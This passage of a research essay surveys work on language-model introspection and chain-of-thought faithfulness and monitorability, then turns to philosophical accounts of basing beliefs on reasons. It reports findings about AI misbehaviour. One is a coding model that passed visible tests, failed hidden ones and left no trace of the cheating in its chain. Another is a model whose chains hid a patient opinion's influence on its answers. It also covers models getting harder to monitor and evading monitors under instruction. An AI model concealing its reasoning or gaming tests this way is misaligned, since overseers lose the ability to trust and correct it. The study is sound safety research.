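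When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lindsey had earlier found that a version of Claude Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the wrong guesses and the injected concepts, though one would be expected if the models could partly identify what had been injected. The guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the concept was.

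They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model names the right concept, they think this is because the injection makes it more likely to say that word. Two further experiments support this view. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". This helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, and Qwen then mentioned the concept far less often.

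Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, since the models seem to combine a real signal with an invented account of it. In such a case, the report "I detect a thought about apples" would be right that a thought was injected but wrong about its subject, and readers couldn't tell from the sentence which part to trust.

Simple detection rates exaggerate how well models detect injected thoughts. Lindsey had ruled out a general tendency to say yes, but Lederman and Mahowald asked control questions much closer to the original one. When they asked Qwen whether another model had received an injected thought, at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. At one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It still reported its own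 injected thoughts more often at that layer than it said yes to any of these control questions, so some of the effect remains.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an altered hidden state from an odd prompt. They added trials in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original trials, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts.

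That result alone is weak evidence, because the models could choose only between an injection and no intervention, and neither describes an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed. The models' success on the original task could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

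The researchers could not test Claude this way because outsiders can't alter its hidden states. However, Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and, when asked, name a concept he had injected while they read it. This shows that they can partly separate text from injected content, but not that they can tell which kind of intervention caused an irregularity. Singh and colleagues concede that a real internal monitor might represent a state's content without knowing where the state came from. Their experiment shows that the original task is not enough to establish introspection, but it leaves open whether some models can introspect.

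### Information that does not reach the report

A model might fail to report a change because the change left no usable trace. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested this possibility in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered parts of a model's computation, such as a hidden state or a single attention component, while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question. He then asked the model whether anything had changed and compared its replies with those from unaltered runs.

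Ferrara measured how often an altered run received a higher detection score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. The models scored 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe could tell altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, and it made no errors by the last layer, so the models contained information about the changes that they did not report. A model trained specifically to report such changes scored close to 1.

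One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same reply, but its stated confidence was lower on altered runs, which separated them from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647. Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in their much larger models. When a model denied detecting an injected thought, its middle layers had often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on ordinary trials, before the late layers reversed this.

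Ferrara's models are much smaller than Claude or the two that Lederman and Mahowald tested, and he used different interventions, so his result doesn't contradict theirs. It confirms that researchers can sometimes read a fact from a model's hidden states even when the model doesn't report it.

### Computation shared by deciding and reporting

Most of these experiments judge a report by whether it is correct. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), by David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau, instead proposes comparing the computation behind a report with the computation behind the behaviour it describes. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices on behalf of 100 characters with random weights, as in Plunkett's earlier study, and did not train them in self-report.

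The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. Early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those it was using. Three times as far into training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights as accurately. Two of them gave reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the researchers cannot explain why.

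The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. If a preference enters the computation at a late layer, earlier layers that could help put it into words can't use it. When the researchers removed what the model had learned, one layer after another, the later version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version. They also retrained a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its weights accurately, letting only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers change. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

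This suggested a test that doesn't require anyone to read the report. The researchers estimated how much each learned component contributed when a model made a choice and when it reported its weights. This gave two long lists of numbers, a and b, which they compared:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 if choosing and reporting rely on the same components in the same proportions, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The researchers built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to reporting, while layer 49 contributed most to choosing.

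They also tested whether the components caused the behaviour, by switching on only those that mattered most for one task and having the model do the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their behaviour.

The method can't yet judge an individual model, because accurate and inaccurate models overlap in similarity. All the accurate models in this comparison came from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the stage itself may explain some of the difference. The researchers consider high similarity good evidence for a report but low similarity poor evidence against one. They add that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account for unrelated reasons.

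Shared computation is a stronger requirement than accuracy, but it is still not the access that Singh and colleagues require. If a model has stored that Gregor Samsa cares about quiet washing machines, it can use this fact both to choose for him and to report what he cares about. The choice and the report then have a common cause, like the two beliefs in Fernández's snow example, and neither has to represent the other. The report will be right as long as the shared fact determines the choice, but it will leave out anything that later affects only the choice, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

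### States, traits and steps

The weights that Plunkett's models reported are as close as these experiments come to the process behind an answer, but they describe a standing preference. The models gave these reports in conversations where they had stated no choice, and nobody checked whether they had made one internally. A model can also apply the weights in a formula without working through a series of steps. Binder's models predicted results, and Lindsey's and Ferrara's models had to detect a disturbance at one point in the computation.

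A chain of thought raises the separate question of whether the model went from one step to the next in the way it wrote. A model could do well in all of these experiments and still describe its addition as Haiku did, with a carry it never performed. It could also fail all of them and still, like the imagined adder, take its answer from the steps it writes. Most of the experiments ruled out written reasoning so that models could not get their reports by reading their own text.

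The methods for a more direct test already exist. Researchers could choose a sum that they know the model can calculate by more than one internal route, suppress one route so that the model has to use another, and ask the model how it got the answer. If the model's account changed to match the new route, the account would depend on how the model had calculated the sum.

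## Whether the tie lasts, and what a reader can predict from the text

Even if a model's explanation of how it did a sum changed with the method it used, further training could break that link. People who oversee a model by reading its chain of thought therefore need to know whether the text matches the computation now and what keeps it matched.

### Šekrst's argument

Šekrst argues that oversight needs something to ensure that a model's stated reasoning matches its computation, and that ensuring this gives the model access to its own workings. Her main interest is consciousness. On narrative theories, conscious experience partly consists of a story that a mind tells about itself without seeing the processes behind it, as the split-brain patient did when he explained the shovel. A model's account of its reasoning would not be that kind of story if the model had reliable access to its own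 computation. If Šekrst is right, making chains of thought faithful would remove the feature that makes them relevant to these theories.

Her first premise is that a model's text can match its computation even if the model has no access to that computation, as in her Dallas example, because the same training shaped both. Similarly, two clocks in a shop can show the same time because the owner set both, although neither drives the other. The second premise is that such a match lasts only until training gives the model an incentive to break it. The third is that nobody who works on oversight would accept a match that can break this way, presumably because they most need the text to match the computation when the model has a reason to write something else.

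Her fourth premise is that people can ensure that the text matches the computation only by making the model generate the text from it, rather than alongside it. She thinks two existing proposals work this way: process supervision, which rewards the reasoning steps as well as the answer, and checking written steps against attribution graphs. She concludes that once this causal link is in place, the model has exactly the access that the storyteller lacks in narrative theories.

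Šekrst also considers whether introspection could help, since a model that observed itself might write text that matches its workings without anyone enforcing the match. At present, models sometimes report injected concepts when nobody has injected any, and a reader cannot tell these reports from the true ones. If introspection became reliable enough for oversight, the model would again have access to its workings. She concedes that this access could never be complete. A full report would have to include the process of writing it, so any finite system has to select and compress.

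The second premise may make the match sound more fragile than it is. A model learns the ordinary use of words from a huge amount of human text, and a small change in later rewards might not undo that. But Šekrst is right that this doesn't guarantee the match will last, and the conclusion depends much more on her last step.

### A causal link without access

The imagined adder's text is already causally linked to its computation, because the adder takes its answer from the lines it writes. Real models must do the same to solve a problem that needs more successive steps than one forward pass allows. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that a result in a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass.

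In such a case the architecture secures the link, so it doesn't depend on rewarding the model for honesty or on the model observing itself. The adder stores the carry in the line "carry the 1" itself, rather than storing it elsewhere and reporting it there.

Šekrst could reply that this isn't enough, because the Catalan program that adds 10 to every number also needs its list, and the list misleads anyone who reads it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use tokens with private meanings, or write harmless reasoning while other relevant reasoning stays in its hidden states. But they expect models to use words roughly as people do because models learn from human text. If they are right, the model's need for working memory and its language habits together keep the text readable and relevant, and neither is a way for the model to inspect its own states.

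An after-the-fact explanation has no such support because it is not a stage of the computation it describes, so something else would have to make it depend on that computation. Even then, the dependence would not necessarily mean that the model has introspective access, since a pocket calculator's output also depends on its computation and the calculator has no such access.

Šekrst's last step therefore seems to rely on two meanings of "access". If a model has access whenever its computation causes its text, the step is true by definition. But the split-brain patient's words also came from processes in his brain, so this can't be the kind of access that the storyteller lacks in narrative theories. If access means that the model reads its own states and represents them as its own, a causal link alone does not give the model access.

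Šekrst's examples of enforcement don't give the model introspective access either. When researchers check a model's written steps against an attribution graph, they read the graph, and the model only receives a reward. She herself says that training pressure could align the text with the computation from the outside while the model lacks introspective access.

A weaker version of Šekrst's claim may still be true. If training rewarded accurate accounts of many different computations, including ones that never pass through the text, the model's easiest solution might be a component that reads its hidden states. Ferrara trained a model to report changes to its own computation with near-perfect accuracy, although a simple threshold rule like the one Singh and colleagues describe might achieve the same accuracy. Whether enforcement produces access is an empirical question about what training builds,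 and Šekrst's argument does not settle it.

### What could weaken the tie

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning text might be monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. The model may *need* to write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may merely *tend* to write it out. A tendency can help a reader catch misbehaviour, but it can disappear without making the model any worse at the task.

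Several developments could weaken the tie between a model's written reasoning and how it reaches its answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers gives models no incentive to reason in readable English, and earlier research suggests that their reasoning can become less readable under such training. Developers might also reward the chain of thought for being short or inoffensive, which can make it less informative. Even if they reward only the final answer, the chain of thought may change, because the same parameters produce both. New architectures could do long reasoning in hidden states and no longer need the text.

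*Monitorability* is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. Korbak and colleagues stress that a chain of thought can be useful for oversight without fully representing the model's reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) present monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness and propose two scores for it. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output.

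### Training for monitorability

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to strengthen the tie deliberately. They rewarded chains of thought that carry information about the model's output beyond what the prompt already gives, a quantity called conditional mutual information. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the output, the reward for chain zᵢ with output oᵢ is

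rᵢ = log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

The first term is high if the output is likely after the model's own chain, and the second is high if the output is likely after any of the chains. In an invented example, a model writes two chains and answers A after the first. The probability of A is 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, so the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both chains, the reward is zero because the answer doesn't depend on which chain the model wrote.

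A model could increase this reward by learning a code that links its chains to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalised the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain.

Their first experiment began with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to write shorter chains. Another language model rated the chains for coverage and legibility, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 4. On difficult science questions, shortening had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

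These ratings come from reading the chains, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness that way applies to them. Anwar and colleagues also tested whether passages in the chains affected the answer. The share of chains with at least one passage that changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the margins of error overlap widely.

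They found clearer improvements when monitors had to predict behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on three sets of harmful requests. Other models, acting as monitors, then read the request and part of the chain of thought and predicted whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy rose on all three sets. On one set, it rose from 61% to 70% for one monitor and from 64% to 75% for another.

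A further experiment started with a small coding model that often passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and wrote nothing in its chain to suggest this. The new training reduced this kind of cheating from 86% of attempts to 27%. A monitor that had caught 1.4% of the cheating now caught 37%, with false alarms on 4% of the other attempts. Part of the gain therefore came from a change in behaviour, which Anwar and colleagues call "replacement". They use "revelation" for cases where the model behaves as before but its chain now shows what it is doing. By swapping chains between the old and new models, they found that the code improved mainly because of the new chains, which the old model could already turn into correct code.

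Replacement resembles what Wilson and Kraft observed in people, whose attitudes often change to fit the reasons they give. In both cases the stated reasons become a better guide, but partly because what they describe has changed.

The experiments also bear on Šekrst's argument, because the reward depends only on how likely outputs are after various texts and does not require the model to read its hidden states. Training therefore strengthened a causal tie without rewarding introspective access. Šekrst could answer that this tie links the text to the output, not to the hidden computation, and Anwar and colleagues agree that monitorability is weaker than complete faithfulness. They also tested mostly models they had deliberately degraded, so it is uncertain whether the method would work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

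### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that didn't push Astra to evade monitoring, a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it or which theorem it had used (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

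Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain lengths, though most of the difference disappears at greater lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and some of the chains are empty or nearly so. An empty chain doesn't misdescribe anything, so much of the decline is lost information rather than more false accounts.

Two sets of tests are exceptions. In one, which uses health questions to test the influence of a patient's opinion, Astra's long chains also remained harder to monitor than Sol's. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that appeared independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. So a model's chain is not always more revealing than its final answer.

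Astra also did far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, including on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. This weakens the link that Korbak and colleagues thought most dependable, because a model that can do a task without a chain no longer needs to write one. Astra also became better at controlling what appears in its chain, especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chains, and quite confident that a change of architecture did not cause the difference, but it was still investigating what did.

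Despite these results, OpenAI reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to try. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, which suggests that it would still have to write out its reasoning for tasks it can't do without a chain of thought.

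Later work suggests that the decline extends beyond one model. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control one. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training also reasoned better without a chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own pre-release testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

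This partly supports Šekrst's claim that an unsecured match will not last. But she expected it to fail when a model gains an incentive to break it, whereas much of Astra's decline seems to have occurred for the simpler reason that the model needs the text less.

### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

If models need their written reasoning less, more of their explanations will describe answers that the text did not help to produce. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore propose a measure of faithfulness that doesn't require the text to have caused the answer. They judge an explanation by whether it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict.

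Hint tests work only if the hint changes the model's answer, and recent models often ignore hints. According to a summary by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a model says that a 45-year-old patient does not have heart disease, and gives as its main reason that exercise causes him no chest pain. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient who does have chest pain during exercise. Without the explanation, the observer might expect the same answer, but the explanation gives them some reason to expect a different one. The researchers then ask the model about the second patient and compare its answer with the prediction.

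If A₀ is how often observers are right without the explanation and A₁ how often they are right with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

In a made-up example, observers predict 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations removed a net 9 of the 30 errors, so the gain is 9/30, or 30%. If correct predictions instead fell to 64, the gain would be −6/30, or −20%, and the explanations would be misleading on average.

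Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. In six of the seven sets of questions, the two people or cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. This also held when the observers read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

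The average gain ranged from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve, again killing the men.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The smallest models had the highest rates. Some of these errors may occur because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently is hard to predict from any explanation. But this inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. For Gemma-3-27B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answers could reach an estimated gain of 91%, while the model's explanations achieved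 35%.

### Explanations written by another model

An explanation might help observers just by giving sensible reasons for the answer, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models from each family, and the table shows the average gains.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
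|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were slightly better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The Gemma models showed an advantage even though they write no reasoning traces, while some of the other families might have benefited from drawing on their own.

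They also mention the simpler possibility that models learned facts about their own behaviour in training and do not observe how they reach each answer. The comparison also leaves out closely related models. Song, Mahowald and Hu found that similar models tend to agree, so another Gemma model might explain Gemma's answers as well as Gemma does.

The small size of the advantage is at least as important. Other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, even though those models had no access to the computation they were explaining. This is presumably because capable models tend to weigh the details of a medical case or a job in similar ways.

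### Whether prediction is faithfulness

Prediction is a useful standard because it applies to both chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what a model's "reasoning process" is. It also measures something people want from explanations. If a model says that a male applicant's sex played no part in its recommendation, a reader would naturally predict the same recommendation for an otherwise identical woman.

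But if predictive value were the same as faithfulness, Gemini's explanation of Claude's answer would be almost as faithful as Claude's own. Both could plausibly describe the criteria behind the answer equally well if "criteria" means a pattern in Claude's answers, but that doesn't show that either describes how Claude arrived at this one. Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption that would justify inferring faithfulness from predictive value, that models which make the same predictions use the same reasoning process, but the two adders are a counterexample.

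The measure also depends heavily on the choice of inputs, as Haiku's false account of adding 36 and 59 shows. If Haiku gets all such sums right, an observer can predict its answers perfectly without any explanation. A₀ is then 1, and the measure is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Harder sums, on which Haiku makes mistakes, would be more revealing. If it used the school method and forgot a carry, which could happen only in sums that need a carry, its answer would be 10 too low. A poor estimate of the total could make the answer 10 too high or too low in any sum. An observer who believed Haiku's account would therefore mispredict some of its mistakes. Good predictions are stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful when they cover cases where different methods would give different answers.

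An explanation can also be faithful but have little predictive value. Suppose a model makes a rare arithmetic slip, writes down the wrong number, and uses it to reach its answer. The text accurately shows how the model got that answer, but an observer who expected the same slip in the next calculation would usually be wrong.

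## Whether dependence is enough

When a model writes down a wrong number and then calculates with it, it seems natural to call that number the model's reason for its answer. The debate about faithfulness resembles a decades-old debate in philosophy about what makes something a person's reason for a belief. Some philosophers think the reason must cause the belief, while others think the person must regard it as a good reason.

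*Basing* is philosophers' term for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Basing a belief on a good reason takes more than having that reason. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter imagine Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast of a 95% chance of rain. She doesn't trust forecasts, and believes it will rain only because she woke up feeling sure of it. She has a good reason for her belief but doesn't base the belief on it.

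These philosophers write about people. Except where David Chalmers is discussed, the comparisons with language models below extend their arguments and are not their own claims.

### Reasons as causes

On causal accounts, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes it. These accounts are the most common, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. The reason may produce the belief, or it may sustain it as a rope holds up a hanging plant. Some philosophers think the reason need only have produced the belief, because people can justifiably believe that tigers are native to Asia long after forgetting how they learned it.

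But not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops their tea and scalds their leg. Their belief that they saw Sylvia helped cause their belief that their leg hurts, but it isn't their reason for believing it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a causal account has to explain how it differs from the ordinary kind.

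Kevin McCain answers that a reason must be a *direct* cause. He defines causes by intervention. Setting aside redundant causes, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way. The belief about Sylvia affects the belief about the leg only through the tea and the pain, so the belief about the leg isn't based on the belief about Sylvia. McCain also requires a person's reasons to be enough to keep the belief in place without any of its other direct causes.

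The tests that edit a chain of thought have much the same structure. But McCain's account is too narrow for someone reading a chain. If a model works out a sum in three lines, each using the one before, the first line affects the answer only through the other two, so on McCain's account the answer would be based on the third line alone. McCain accepts this consequence for people, saying that a conclusion can *depend* on earlier premises without being based on them.

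Direct causes can be deviant too. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, cites a case from John Turri in which, because of a neural malfunction, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. Turri's account requires the causal link to manifest a cognitive trait, such as a habit of trusting one's eyes or following a certain pattern of inference, and Wilt's malfunction manifests no such trait. Ru Ye proposes instead that the reason must cause the belief *because* the person believes the reason supports it. This makes the person's own view of their reasons part of the account.

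### The superstitious lawyer

Doxastic accounts go further and hold that a person bases a belief on a reason simply by believing, in a suitable way, that it is a good reason. The best-known case in their favour is Keith Lehrer's 1971 story of a lawyer whose client has committed seven grisly murders. Everyone believes that the client also committed an eighth, but the lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of that one.

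The lawyer then goes back to the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves his client is innocent, and recognises that the proof works. But the crimes are so horrifying that he badly wants to believe the police have found the murderer of all eight victims, and the proof alone could not overcome that wish. He keeps believing his client is innocent only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge, which suggests that a belief can rest on a reason that does not cause it.

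Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing because it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, or is justified in believing it, if he believes it solely because of the cards. Bondy and Carter reply with a simpler case, in which brain scientists have made evidence about a client's guilt causally inert in a lawyer's mind. She reasons through the evidence carefully and recognises that it supports her belief in her client's innocence. They argue that she has drawn a normal inference, and challenge causal theorists to explain why it should matter that the evidence had no effect.

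Marshall Swain proposed as a compromise that the tarot-reading lawyer's proof counts as a reason for his belief because it *would* have caused the belief if the cards had not. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. If she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, when she actually reasoned from the length to the period. Similarly, a model might follow its written steps if researchers blocked its other route to the answer, but that doesn't show that it followed them this time.

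Doxastic accounts have a problem of their own, because people can acquire beliefs about their reasons too easily. Suppose Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader says, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be strange if all his other beliefs now rested on his belief in God. On Keith Korcz's mixed account, a belief can rest on a reason through either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason. Ezekiel's belief about his reason isn't suitable, because he got it from the leader rather than from the reason and the beliefs it is supposed to support.

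Someone interested in faithfulness doesn't need to settle whether Lehrer was right. If people ask the lawyer why he believes his client is innocent and he describes the proof, he has given them an excellent justification. But he would go on believing if they refuted the proof, and he would stop if they destroyed his faith in the cards. A model is in a similar position if it settles on 95 before it starts writing and then writes correct working for 95. Even if its answer does, in a good sense, rest on the working, that isn't what an overseer wants to know.

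### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) argues that inference requires both a cause and a view about the reason. His example is someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The first two thoughts have to cause the third, but he thinks this is not enough. When a habitually depressed person thinks "I am having so much fun", this may regularly and directly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the person hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

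Boghossian's explanation is that the depressed person does not take the first thought to support the second. Under his "taking condition", anyone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. He thinks reasoning is something a person does to work out what follows from other things they believe, not something that merely happens to them.

If this condition applied to chains of thought, written steps that produce a model's answer would not be enough; the model would also have to represent the steps as supporting the answer. That still wouldn't be introspective access, because representing that one claim supports another differs from representing one's own hidden states. But Boghossian also holds that a person who reasons is aware, or can become aware, of why they are moving from some beliefs to others, which is much closer to introspective access.

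The best-known difficulty goes back to Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He challenges Achilles to make him accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles proposes a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but still asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles then asks him to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later, Achilles has nearly filled the notebook with such premises, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted the conclusion.

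If taking the premises to support the conclusion just adds a premise, the reasoner must also take the larger set to support it, and so on without end. Boghossian agrees that the taking can't be a premise. It could instead be a background belief that the premises support the conclusion. He objects that a premise differs from a background belief because the conclusion is based on the premise, and basing is the notion he was trying to explain.

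McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, raise other problems. Children and perhaps animals seem to reason without having the concept of one thing supporting another. A detective's belief that fingerprints on a weapon support the butler's guilt would also have to be rational, and it is hard to see how it could be unless the detective had inferred it from something more general. That inference would require another taking. Treating the taking as an intuition might avoid the last problem, but it would still be unclear how the intuition leads anyone to the conclusion.

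The condition doesn't rule out deviant causes either. Boghossian admits in a footnote that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way". Bondy and Carter discuss an example from Ram Neta in which Roderick, on his deathbed, learns that his one achievement, a solution to a philosophical problem, doesn't work. He believes that this shows his life was worthless, falls into despair, and comes to believe *out of despair* that it was. He meets the condition as most people would understand it, but he hasn't drawn an inference. Bondy and Carter respond that he would also have to believe that his particular belief about the failed solution supports his particular belief about his life. But it seems he could believe this too and still be moved only by despair.

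McHugh and Way conclude that once philosophers have found the right kind of causal connection, Boghossian's taking condition will be unnecessary. Wright (2012) also thinks Boghossian should drop it. McHugh and Way do accept the weaker claim that anyone who infers a conclusion *treats* the premises as supporting it, and would be irrational to draw the conclusion while denying that support. But people can treat something as support without representing it as support. For example, the imagined adder treats "carry the 1" as support for 95 when it uses that line to work out the tens.

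People also seem to respond to reasons that they cannot identify. In Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning*, someone in a queue at the post office listens to the clerk and concludes that she is kind. The person is responding to her tone of voice, her expressions and the way she handles the packages, but couldn't identify these as the reasons. Siegel argues that this is an inference because how well the conclusion is supported depends on what the person is responding to. If people can base a conclusion on features they don't notice themselves using, it is hard to see why a model should have to observe its own steps to reason from them.

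### The argument that faithfulness needs access

The debate about basing helps to test two arguments about models, one for requiring access and one for settling for dependence. Both are reconstructions, not any one philosopher's argument. The argument for access is:

1. A faithful statement is a report.
2. A report needs a source in what it reports.
3. So a faithful statement needs access to what it reports.

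The first premise fits Haiku's claim that it carried the one, which is about how Haiku got its answer. It doesn't fit most lines of a chain of thought, which are about the problem rather than the model. A defender could reply that people who show the chain as "the model's reasoning" present every line as a report, but then they are the ones making the report. When a student hands in her rough working, she implies that this is how she got the answer. The working can support that claim even if she never paid attention to how she was thinking.

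The second premise is stronger. To tell people about a particular process, a report has to depend on that process in some way. An explanation can be correct without this dependence, as when people explain a choice by a general theory that happens to be true in their case. But they would have given the same explanation if the cause had been different, so a listener learns nothing from it about that particular choice.

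The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a report can have a source other than introspective access. The adder can explain its answer by rereading the line "carry the 1". A model can draw on the same stored preference when it makes a choice and when it describes what it prefers. A defender of access could say that sources like these work only for the facts they are linked to, whereas a system with real access to its own processing could answer questions nobody prepared it for. This is a good reason to want access, but it doesn't show that a report with a narrower source is unfaithful.

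### The argument that dependence is enough

The argument on the other side is:

1. Faithfulness matters because a faithful text shows what moved the answer.
2. A step that helps to produce the answer shows this, whether or not anything observes the step.
3. So dependence is enough for faithfulness.

One objection is that the first premise explains why faithfulness matters but not what it is. A smoke alarm matters because it warns people of fire, but a neighbour who shouts "fire" also warns them and isn't a smoke alarm. Similarly, the argument could show only that dependence gives people what they want from faithfulness. Its defenders can accept this, because someone who oversees a model would lose little by settling for dependence as long as the second premise is true.

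If Siegel is right, the post office case supports part of the second premise. The person bases their conclusion on the clerk's manner without noticing that they are responding to it. Boghossian could deny that this is an inference, because he thinks people who reason must be able to become aware of why they reach their conclusions. But the premise also assumes that a step that helps produce an answer shows why the model gave it. The filler-token experiments, in which models did better when they wrote dots or counted before answering, suggest that this assumption may be false.

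### Length as a deviant cause

Suppose a model writes three sensible sentences about a puzzle, and they help it only by giving it more forward passes. The sentences help cause the answer, just as seeing Sylvia helps cause someone to believe that their leg hurts. In both cases, the content of the cause has nothing to do with the effect. A reader would therefore be wrong to take the sentences for the model's reasons, even though the answer depends on them.

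Let A(x, c) be the answer to question x after text c, ignoring the randomness of sampling. The answer depends only on the length of the text if

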